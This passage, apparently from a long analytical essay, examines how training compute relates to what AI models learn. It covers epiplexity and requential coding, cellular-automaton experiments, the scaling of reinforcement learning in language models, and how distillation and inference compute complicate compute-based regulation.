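Their stricter alternative is requential coding, which Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe in more detail. It uses a teacher network, which trains on real data, and a student network, which the code describes:

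1. The student generates numbered samples from a random seed that the receiver also has.
2. The teacher accepts one, by a rule that makes the accepted samples follow the teacher's own distribution.
3. The sender transmits the number of the accepted sample.
4. The sender's and receiver's copies of the student both train on it.

The receiver can rebuild the student without the teacher. Apart from a small overhead, each message takes as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, so the code is long only where the two disagree. If both give a coin a 50% chance of heads, recording the toss takes 1 bit in prequential coding and almost none in requential coding. If the teacher has learned that heads comes up 90% of the time and the student still predicts 50%, the message takes about 0.53 bits.

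Requential coding gives a valid code with a known running time. Finzi and colleagues found that estimates from the loss curve were typically several times larger than those from requential coding, but the two methods ranked datasets similarly. They recommend the loss curve for rough comparisons because requential coding was 2 to 10 times slower. Qiu and colleagues report code lengths of about 1 bit per parameter for language models with compute divided well between parameters and data. Among models with equal loss, larger ones had much shorter codes, so parameter count is a poor measure of what a model has learned.

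### Three rules with the same amount of computation

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to test how much structure a simple calculation can produce. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell gets a new value that depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the new value for each of the eight possible patterns of three cells, so eight bits specify it completely, and there are 256 rules.

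Rules 15, 30 and 54 are almost the same program. Rule 30 differs from each of the other two in only two of its eight bits:

| Rule | Eight bits | New value of a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 00001111 | The opposite of its left neighbour |
| 30 | 00011110 | The left neighbour, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 |
| 54 | 00110110 | The cell's old value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 |

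The researchers ran each rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells. The starting rows had already gone through 1,000 steps, to get past the uninteresting behaviour that follows a random start. They then trained transformers of many sizes to predict the final row directly from the starting row, and used requential coding to estimate the amounts of structure and randomness in 100 million tokens of final rows.

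| Rule | What happened to the loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell quickly, then levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Did not improve | High | Low |
| 54 | Kept falling as compute increased | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy because each step only shifts the row and flips every cell, and over 48 steps the flips cancel out. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing useful. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network can predict part of the result by learning to recognise these patterns.

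Generating an example took the same 48 updates of 64 cells under every rule, and the researchers trained the same range of networks on each, so a count of FLOP would not distinguish the rules. Yet even with the training method and dataset size held fixed, the networks learned close to nothing per FLOP from two of the rules and a substantial amount from the third. This is a counterexample to treating compute as an amount of knowledge, though it comes from small networks and an artificial task.

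The result for rule 30 also depends on the network. In another experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for 8 steps instead of 48, and their networks learned to predict the outcome essentially perfectly. The data from 48 steps looks random only to a network that can't carry out that many steps before answering.

### When more compute finds more structure

Epiplexity usually grows with the observer's compute. Finzi and colleagues derive this from the assumptions that larger models learn more from each token and that increasing only the model's size or only its data brings diminishing returns. With more compute, it is therefore best to train a larger model on more data, which normally extracts more structure and leaves less apparent randomness.

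Epiplexity for a fixed dataset grows slowly with compute. In a calculation from Hoffmann's scaling law, it initially rises in proportion to compute to the power 0.19, so ten times the compute yields about 1.5 times as much structure. It then approaches a limit set by the size of the dataset. Ten times as much data of the same kind raises that limit about fivefold.

More compute can also reduce epiplexity, as a second experiment with rule 54 shows. The networks had to predict the row after 64 steps. Some did so directly, while others first wrote out the row after every four steps. With little compute, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as they learned more about the travelling patterns. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave the shorter description, and epiplexity fell sharply. They had probably learned the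 rule itself, which is much shorter than a description of the patterns and their collisions but takes more computation to apply.

Chess has the same property in theory, since the program for an exhaustive search is short but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. By this account, AlphaZero's network is large because a player without enough compute for that search needs opening theory, judgements about pieces and thousands of familiar patterns. A player with unlimited compute would play better and need to know less, so epiplexity does not measure capability either.

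Finzi and colleagues think such reversals are uncommon for natural data at realistic budgets. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that epiplexity can also collapse if the learner is given the code of the simulator that produced its data. The code helps only a learner with enough compute to run it, so a chess player who knows the rules still has plenty to learn.

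The account of AlphaZero is an argument by analogy, since Finzi and colleagues did not estimate the epiplexity of any self-play system. The loss-curve method would be difficult to apply to self-play because it works best when all the training data comes from one fixed source, and in self-play the games change as the player improves.

### Structure and usefulness

Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that a model has learned anything useful for a given task. They trained models on human chess games written in two ways, with the moves either before or after the final board position. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and at larger compute budgets, putting the position first gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After the same fine-tuning, models trained with the position first were clearly better than the others at judging which side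 was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks as "largely untested". They trained one small model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between the text's estimated epiplexity and the model's average accuracy on seven tests. With only five points, the result is barely significant (p = 0.05).

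They then chose training data to raise epiplexity as quickly as possible. This required a new approximation, because the usual estimate needs the final loss, which is known only after training. A model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 43.3% on average with this method, 42.8% with the best existing selection method and 42.2% without selection. For a model about a tenth the size, the scores were 39.5%, 39.4% and 38.7%. The amount of structure extracted therefore seems to predict general usefulness to some extent, but choosing data by this measure has so far brought only small gains.

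### Logical depth and sophistication

Two older measures were also meant to capture what makes an object more than random or repetitive. Charles Bennett's logical depth (1988) is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program takes to produce the object. Moshe Koppel's sophistication (1988) is the length of the structural part of an object's shortest description, excluding the part that only specifies random details. The table, which follows the account by Finzi and colleagues, applies all four measures to the output of a slow pseudorandom generator and to a network trained by self-play.

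| Measure | What it counts | Slow generator's output | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Length of the shortest program | Low | Low |
| Logical depth | Running time of a nearly shortest program | High | High |
| Sophistication | Length of the structural part, with unlimited time | Low | Low |
| Epiplexity | Length of the structural part, with limited time | Almost none | High, if the analogy holds |

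Logical depth is the closest of these to training compute, because it counts computation that can't be skipped. It also has the same weakness, since a long calculation can produce digits from which nobody can learn anything. Sophistication separates structure from randomness, but it assumes unlimited computing time, and under that assumption most of the structure that self-play creates disappears. It is also hard to apply, because mathematicians can prove that highly sophisticated strings exist but can't prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain limit, typically a few thousand bits.

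Simply adding a time limit to sophistication doesn't work, because one short program that runs any other program and stops it after a set time could serve as the "structure" of every string. Epiplexity avoids this problem by describing a probability distribution instead of a single string.

### Objections and later work

The theorems about epiplexity prove less than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues show, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. This bound guarantees very little structure even in an enormous dataset. They think there is probably no general limit on how far the structure in a program's output can exceed the program's length, but they have not proved it.

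*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) calls epiplexity a static quantity that describes how much structure is available, regardless of how a model learns. Two training runs with equal compute and the same data could therefore extract very different amounts of that structure. This limitation applies more to the definition than to the estimates, which come from actual training runs and so depend on how well those runs went.

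*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) answers the original puzzle differently. It argues that the data processing inequality applies only to a closed system, and that synthetic data helps only when an outside signal enters, for example from a verifier or an environment. This describes a language model well when people or laboratory tests check its answers. It explains less about AlphaZero, where the only outside signal is the rules of the game. The rules are short and fixed, and every game's result can be calculated from them.

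A similar condition applies to language models that write their own training tasks. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that such a model keeps improving only while its new tasks keep adding structure it can learn. Repeating tasks the model has mastered would be like training on rule 15, and attempting impossible tasks would be like training on rule 30.

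*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) reports the most direct test outside games. The models start from random initialisation and train on no human data. A generator writes programs, a computer runs them, and a learner trains to predict the bytes they output. RL rewards the generator for programs whose output pushes the learner's parameters in the direction they have recently been moving. This is meant to keep the material at the limit of what the learner can do.

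The learner's loss on natural data fell predictably as compute increased, although it had never trained on natural data. It also learned to solve unfamiliar tasks from examples in its input, without further training. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that synthetic data needs an outside signal, unless the programming language and the design of the system count as such a signal. A lower loss on natural data is still far from useful skill. A model trained this way could learn general patterns such as repetition and nesting, but it could not learn the name of a particular city from its own programs, however much compute it used.

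## What more reinforcement learning compute has bought in leading language models

Nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's training compute went to reinforcement learning (RL), but RL was at first a very small part of language model training. Since 2024, companies have increased RL compute tenfold several times. The results are the closest thing to a large-scale test of how more RL compute affects capability, although the companies publish few of the numbers needed to interpret them.

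### How large the RL stage has become

Even the better-documented cases are uncertain. The 3.75% share quoted earlier for DeepSeek's R1-Zero compares hours of chip time. Chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining, because generating text one token at a time leaves much of their capacity idle. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that RL reaches 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed and pretraining 15 to 35%. On those assumptions, R1-Zero's 100,000 hours come to between 2 × 10²² and 7 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6 to 2.4% of pretraining compute. Epoch's estimate for R1 was about 20% of pretraining compute. R1 had its own RL stage, but the two models' RL compute seems unlikely to have differed by a factor of eight or more.

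Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said Grok 4 took ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reproduces a chart from xAI's July 2025 launch video that suggests Grok 4's RL compute about equaled its pretraining compute. If the chart shows chip time rather than FLOP, RL's share of the total FLOP was probably closer to a third than a half.

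Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its coding model Composer 1.5 by scaling RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model (*Introducing Composer 1.5*, 2026). Post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says additional training and RL used 85% of all compute, almost six times what went into the base model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

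| Model | RL compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% of pretraining in chip time, perhaps 0.6–2.4% in FLOP | Disclosed hours, assumed efficiency |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% of pretraining | Outside estimate |
| OpenAI o3 | 10 times o1 | Company statement |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | Perhaps 10 times o3 | Ord's inference from performance charts |
| Grok 4 | About equal to pretraining | Company chart |
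| Composer 1.5 | Post-training exceeds pretraining | Company statement |
| Composer 2.5 | Up to 85% of the total, including other further training | Company statement |

There appear to be no public figures for calculating reinforcement learning's share of training compute in the leading closed models of 2026. When OpenAI launched o1, it removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts.

### An S-shaped curve

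Khatri and colleagues set out to give RL the kind of predictive curve that pretraining already had. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on the project, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 updates they tested it on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, with 16 attempts at each. The average success rate R followed an S-shaped curve in RL compute C:

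R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The table shows an invented run with R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, C_mid = 10,000 chip-hours and B = 2, which is close to the steepness of the paper's best recipe.

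| RL compute (chip-hours) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 28.0% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 52.0% |
| 40,000 | 57.6% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% |

The second 10,000 hours add 12 percentage points, and the last 60,000 add two. The amount of RL compute is therefore a poor measure of how much a model gained unless one also knows where on the curve the run stopped.

In the largest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the model's performance up to 100,000. A larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, also followed its forecast from 16,000 to 45,000 chip-hours. The 100,000-hour run was about six times the size of ProRL. At the efficiency Epoch assumes, it used roughly 5 × 10²² to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the top of that range is comparable to the estimates for AlphaGo Zero.

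Some design choices raised the ceiling. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update depends on the ratio of those probabilities. Calculating the model's last layer in 32-bit precision reduced the mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. According to the fitted curves, no amount of extra compute would have taken the old version past 52%, so the change has no finite compute-equivalent gain at scores above that. Changing the loss function, allowing longer attempts, using larger batches and starting from a larger model also raised the ceiling.

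Other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. These included how the trainer averages the loss over attempts, how it normalises scores, and whether generation and training run side by side. The division isn't clean, because when Khatri and colleagues removed single components from their finished recipe, most versions ended near the same ceiling, including one without the precision repair. The effect of that repair evidently ranges from large to almost none, depending on the recipe.

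Some training recipes that performed better with little compute had a lower maximum performance. A developer who chose one of these after a short run would get less from a large amount of compute than a rival who used the same amount on a recipe with a higher maximum.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether early results could forecast the gains from more RL compute on tasks unlike the training data. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL for 200 steps, fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line in log compute, and then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, a version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics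 and the average score, but less so for coding and planning.

How a developer allocates a given amount of RL compute also matters. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of parallel attempts per problem rises with compute and then levels off, at a point that depends on the model, the number of problems and their difficulty. Khatri and colleagues found that the number of attempts made little difference when the total batch size stayed fixed, at least for moderate batches.

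### What the base model contributes

The same RL compute yields more when the base model is better. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much RL compute. Rush likewise reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss led to better performance after RL.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measured this relationship in chess, where small models are good enough for researchers to vary both stages. The models learned from human games in pretraining, then from written-out lines of play, and then from RL on puzzles with a single correct solution. The researchers ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, and fitted a joint law:

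score ≈ f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term is the score at that reference amount, which rises as pretraining loss falls. The second term is the gain from further RL compute. Its slope g is the gain per tenfold increase, and it grew with the number of pretraining tokens. Longer pretraining therefore gives both a higher starting point for RL and a larger gain from each tenfold increase. The pattern also held for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text.

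Part of what RL adds to a model would not exist without earlier pretraining, so it is hard to justify dividing credit between the two stages in proportion to their compute. There is no single correct way to divide it, because each stage makes the other more valuable.

The law can still help split a compute budget between pretraining and RL. For success on a single attempt, the best share for RL rose with total compute, from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to 28% for one of 680 million. For success within 16 attempts, the larger models gained little or nothing from RL, and extra pretraining often helped more. The best split therefore depends on how capability is measured. These budgets also stop at 10²¹ FLOP, far below the compute of any leading model.

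The researchers also tracked individual moves in the chess models. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often reinforced wrong moves. A model would usually find a move with a starting probability just below 5% within a few dozen attempts, so raising such a move counts as elicitation under the budget definition.

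### Ten thousand times the compute

Ord used OpenAI's launch charts for o1 to roughly compare the effects of RL compute and inference compute, the compute a finished model uses to answer. The charts show accuracy on the AIME over a hundredfold range of each. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute, a slope about half as steep. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through RL would take twice as many factors of ten, or a 10,000-fold increase in compute. A later chart, on another version of the AIME, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% across o1 and then o3 as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

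The 10,000-fold figure is a round number. Extending the trend in the first chart as a straight line gives about 4,300, and extending it as an S-curve between 0 and 100% gives about 11,000. For the second chart, the same two methods give 7,400 and 4,500. All four figures come from one company's models and one kind of mathematics test.

The curve is also far shallower than the one Khatri and colleagues measured. With B = 2, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes four times the compute. OpenAI's charts correspond to a B of about 0.3. One possible reason is that OpenAI trained on a much wider range of problems. If a model learns hard problems only after thousands of times more compute than easy ones, its average score will rise slowly and steadily, even if it learns each kind of problem quickly.

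Ord takes from earlier work that a hundredfold increase in training compute has about the same effect as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, RL compute would have to grow a million-fold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which is roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord notes that a million-fold increase in pretraining compute took OpenAI from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

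The millionfold figure depends on the assumed exchange rate between training and inference compute. In the Hex study by Andy Jones, one of the two works Ord cites, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search compute needed by a factor of about 15. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training compute is equivalent to a 225-fold increase in inference compute, and the equivalent increase in RL compute falls from a millionfold to about 50,000-fold.

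Critics raised a second difficulty, which Ord partly accepted. In his paper, he links the poor returns to the small amount of information in each reward. But if RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining at every stage, a plot of score against the logarithm of compute would shift to the right without changing slope. The slope would be lower only if RL became less efficient as it went on. Lengthening answers can have this effect, as the figures for R1-Zero suggested, and would halve the slope if length grows steadily. One critic guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, while Ord's argument implies three times as many. By that critic's estimate, a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute.

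Ord's practical conclusion, that RL compute can't keep growing so easily for much longer, still largely holds. The tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 might have raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining figure. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A million-fold increase from that point would take about nine and a half years at the fourfold yearly growth in total compute that Epoch estimated. Ord considers an increase of that size impossible for the foreseeable future, and wrote in November 2025 that there might be another jump or two left before RL could no longer be scaled up with little added to total compute.

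Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with much of his analysis but argues that there is little data on RL scaling, and that RL has probably become substantially more efficient since o1 and o3. The precision fix shows how that could happen. A trend based on two models from one company reflects the training recipes of that period and is weak evidence about later ones.

### Whether RL raises the limit on longer thinking

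The exchange rate assumes that more inference compute could have produced the same improvement as more RL. One critic of Ord argued that this misses the main reason for RL. Every model eventually stops improving when it thinks for longer, and RL may raise the level of performance at which that happens. The critic asked whether the purely pretrained version of Grok 4 would match the finished model if it had 100 times the inference compute.

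Ord found that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same scores, and that GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on a programming benchmark and a science benchmark. Such comparisons are possible only at scores the older model can reach, and Ord notes that some models level off below 80% on some benchmarks. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old model levels off at 40% however long it thinks, and a new one levels off at 70%. At a score of 30%, the new model might need a third of the tokens, and someone who measured only there would equate the reinforcement learning with a threefold increase in inference. But no increase in inference would bring the old model to 50%.

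Ord replied that he had already credited RL with making longer reasoning productive, and that users then have to pay for the longer reasoning every time. Both sides agree that an RL-trained model can make good use of more thinking, and differ mainly on whether to count that as a gain from training. It probably should count when the question is what a model learns from RL compute, because the base model makes poor use of a long chain of reasoning, and its developer can't fix that by letting it run longer.

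No one has measured how far RL training raises the limit for leading models. A fair test would give the base model and several checkpoints from its RL training increasing amounts of inference compute until each stopped improving. The comparisons of repeated attempts described earlier are a partial version of this test on small models, and their results were mixed. They also mostly covered many separate attempts rather than a single long one.

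### Depth and breadth

A model could get much better at AIME math problems without improving at anything else. Toby Ord has suggested that RL deepens a model's ability at the tasks it is trained on, without the general gains that came with more pretraining. If so, training compute would become a worse guide to general capability as RL's share of it grew.

Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI compute in online forums, agrees that the gains are narrow but argues that RL with checkable rewards is already strong enough to reach superhuman level in the particular skills developers apply it to. He cites language models reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and says even a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could do so. This suggests that RL can greatly improve a particular skill, but talented people also reach gold-medal level, so the results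 don't show superhuman ability. Nesov thinks general intelligence would need some form of RL as broad as pretraining, because developers now build RL tasks by hand for one skill at a time.

If developers keep adding RL tasks, a model may acquire enough narrow skills to be widely useful, and one of those skills might be preparing training tasks for new jobs. A developer might then sensibly spend most of its compute on RL because some skills come only from RL, even if pretraining gave better returns on every skill that both can teach.

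Equal RL compute on the same data can produce broader gains in one model than in another. Cheng and colleagues gave the Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model the same RL on 48,000 mathematics problems, about 1.6 million rollouts each. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but didn't help on every task.

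The clearest case of transfer was BoxNet, a planning task on which the Qwen model rarely succeeded before RL. After training on mathematics alone, its success rate on single attempts rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. This suggests that RL does more than deepen the trained skill. On the 2024 AIME, which is much closer to its training, the model improved on single attempts but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts.

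Cheng and colleagues explain both effects by supposing that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose a base model picks strategies X, Y and Z with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only X and Y work on the training problems. In their idealised theory, RL removes Z and keeps the ratio of X to Y, which raises their probabilities to 62.5% and 37.5%. The model then improves on new tasks that resemble the training problems and need Y, but now fails on similar-looking tasks that need Z. How broadly RL improves the model therefore depends on which strategies the training problems share with other tasks.

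Their analysis of written solutions partly supports this. The Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question after RL, down from 3.24, in samples of equal size. But 12.7% of its solutions followed a strategy that the base model hadn't used in 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, 11 of the trained model's 16 solutions used binary search, and none of the base model's did. As in the KARL test, though, a larger sample from the base model might have included some of these strategies.

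### What else changed along with the compute

Companies that increased RL compute also changed what they trained on. An RL environment is a task together with the software that runs the model's attempts and scores them. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* attributes a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 to better environments. Its rough guess is that RL on one hard software task costs $10 to $1,000 in compute, so a company could justify spending a similar amount on building the task.

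If that is right, a tenfold increase in RL compute may have come with a comparable increase in human work on the tasks, and some of the gain in a plot of score against compute may be due to that work. Redwood doesn't expect better environments to produce a sudden jump, because it thinks the existing trend already includes steady improvements of this kind. Their inclusion would also make the trend a less reliable measure of the effect of compute alone.

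SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o's base model, which would mean that 18 months of gains came from post-training. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Even if it is true, more reinforcement learning compute is not the only possible explanation, because the environments, the algorithms and the length of the models' answers could also have changed between releases.

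### Results that go beyond what people know

In Go, the best evidence that RL had created knowledge was play that surpassed anything in the human record. The equivalent for a language model would be a correct proof of a theorem that no mathematician had managed to prove, because such a proof can't have come straight from the training text. Experts have to check an ordinary written proof. If the model writes the proof in a formal language, a program such as Lean can check every step, but people must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

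A checked proof would establish that the finished system had gone beyond published mathematics, but not what RL compute contributed. Suppose the invented model with 100 billion parameters had a one in 100,000 chance of finding a certain proof before any RL. A company that made a million attempts with this base model would expect about ten successes. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, this would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a quarter of the compute used in the invented RL stage and a tiny fraction of that used in pretraining. The finished system could therefore produce a proof new to mathematics without RL having created the ability to find it.

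AlphaZero started from random parameters, so RL clearly created its skill, and its developers published the scale of its training. For a closed language model, outsiders usually don't know how much compute went into RL, so they can't relate a result to it. They also usually lack the number of attempts behind the result and access to the base model, so they can't tell whether RL created the ability or elicited one the base model already had. A company could largely answer this question by running its base model on the same problem, with the same checker and budget, and publishing both success rates and the FLOP used for RL.

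## Compute that the count leaves out, and the laws that rely on it

Even if a developer published the FLOP for every stage of a model's training, the total might misrepresent how much capability the model gained. Some of the model's ability may come from another model's training, or from compute it uses while answering. The total may also include operations that added almost nothing to its ability. These errors have legal consequences, because the European Union and California both use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties.

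### Distilled students and models trained with RL

The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares RL directly with distillation, in which a student model trains on a stronger teacher's outputs. DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, programming and science, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question. DeepSeek fine-tuned the other copy, without RL, for two or three passes over 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt.

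| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B with RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled copy did better on every test and probably used less compute. The RL run produced about 5.1 million rollouts, while the fine-tuning processed about 2 million samples, counting repeats. DeepSeek doesn't give average lengths, but if rollouts and samples both averaged 10,000 tokens, RL took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and fine-tuning about 4 × 10²¹, less than a third as much.

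Distillation can help even a much smaller student. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.3% after about 10,000 RL updates, although it started from an older base model. Yue and colleagues found that another distilled model in DeepSeek's family, with 7 billion parameters, could solve problems beyond its base model's range.

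So a short stage of training can add capability that RL on the same base model did not. But the student learned that capability from a teacher that already had it, and *DeepSeek-R1* cautions that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL.

### Whether to count the teacher

DeepSeek made R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) takes this figure from DeepSeek's own report. DeepSeek then used 147,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, R1 and their fine-tuning data, including 5,000 for the data. If the chips ran at 5 to 20% of peak speed, the range Epoch AI assumes for RL, the 147,000 hours come to between 3 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP.

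The extra compute that turned Qwen2.5-32B into its distilled version therefore depends on where the count stops:

| What the count includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| The student's fine-tuning | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Fine-tuning and the creation of the samples | 5 to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Both, plus a sixth of the teacher's training, since DeepSeek distilled six models | 6 × 10²³ |
| Both, plus all of the teacher's training | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |

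The last figure is nearly 900 times the first, for the same student with the same scores.

The right figure depends on the question. A company that had to build everything itself would need the full amount, while one that had downloaded R1, which DeepSeek released openly, would need only the first two items. But no row measures what the student learned. The student was trained on 800,000 samples, which left out much of what R1 had learned. Counting the teacher's full compute for each of the six students would also count the same training six times.

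Even a FLOP count that includes the teacher's compute leaves out the thinking of the people who wrote the text R1 learned from.

In an essay written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI notes that current policies typically count only the compute used to train the student model. An early example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Synthetic training text raises the same problem. For Microsoft's Phi-4, generating this text with GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget, which Epoch considers an extreme case.

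### A chess network that learned from a search program

The teacher's compute is even harder to count when the teacher is not a neural network trained with a lot of compute. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to judge every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds per move to estimate the chance of winning. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates took 8,864 days of engine time, or 24 years on a single processor.

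They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. It plays by choosing the move with the best predicted chance of winning, and never looks ahead. The researchers ran a tournament among several programs:

| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 with 50 ms per move, the teacher | Yes | 2,711 |
| AlphaZero with 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 |
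| Leela Chess Zero, value network alone | No | 2,418 |
| The 270-million-parameter student | No | 2,299 |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | No | 1,992 |

The student reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable. Stockfish also helped the student slightly by choosing among its top moves in overwhelmingly won positions.

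By the 6ND rule, training the student took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Stockfish mostly does integer arithmetic, so a strict count of floating-point operations would put its contribution near zero. Even counting every kind of operation, at a generous 10¹¹ per second, Stockfish's 24 years of running time comes to 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a fiftieth of the student's training compute.

Yet the student depended entirely on those estimates. Stockfish's strength comes from search and years of programming. Its evaluation network learned from an earlier version that used human chess heuristics. Much of what the student gained therefore came from people's work on Stockfish, which no count of operations would include.

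Ruoss and colleagues also think a student trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the program that labels its data, and theirs remained 412 points below Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by self-play as AlphaZero did, has no such teacher, and its network, playing without search, was stronger than the student. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network as reaching grandmaster level without search, but the match it reports was five wins against one player rated above 2,100, which is well below grandmaster level.

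### Longer answers

Training compute also omits the compute a model uses after training. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, OpenAI's first reasoning model at its highest setting. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. Epoch thinks the extra training for o1 probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, but OpenAI has not published the amount or confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o.

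Epoch argues that the same compute would have achieved almost nothing in pretraining. By Hoffmann's scaling law, 10% more compute lowers the reducible loss by only about 1.5%. But the comparison overstates the benefit of RL, because o1 also writes much longer answers than GPT-4o, which use more compute every time.

In October 2025, Toby Ord proposed a way to separate the two effects. Let S_b(t) be the base model's score with answers of t tokens, and S_r(t) the reasoning model's. If the base model normally writes t₀ tokens and the reasoning model t₁, the total gain splits into two parts:

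S_r(t₁) − S_b(t₀) = [S_r(t₀) − S_b(t₀)] + [S_r(t₁) − S_r(t₀)]

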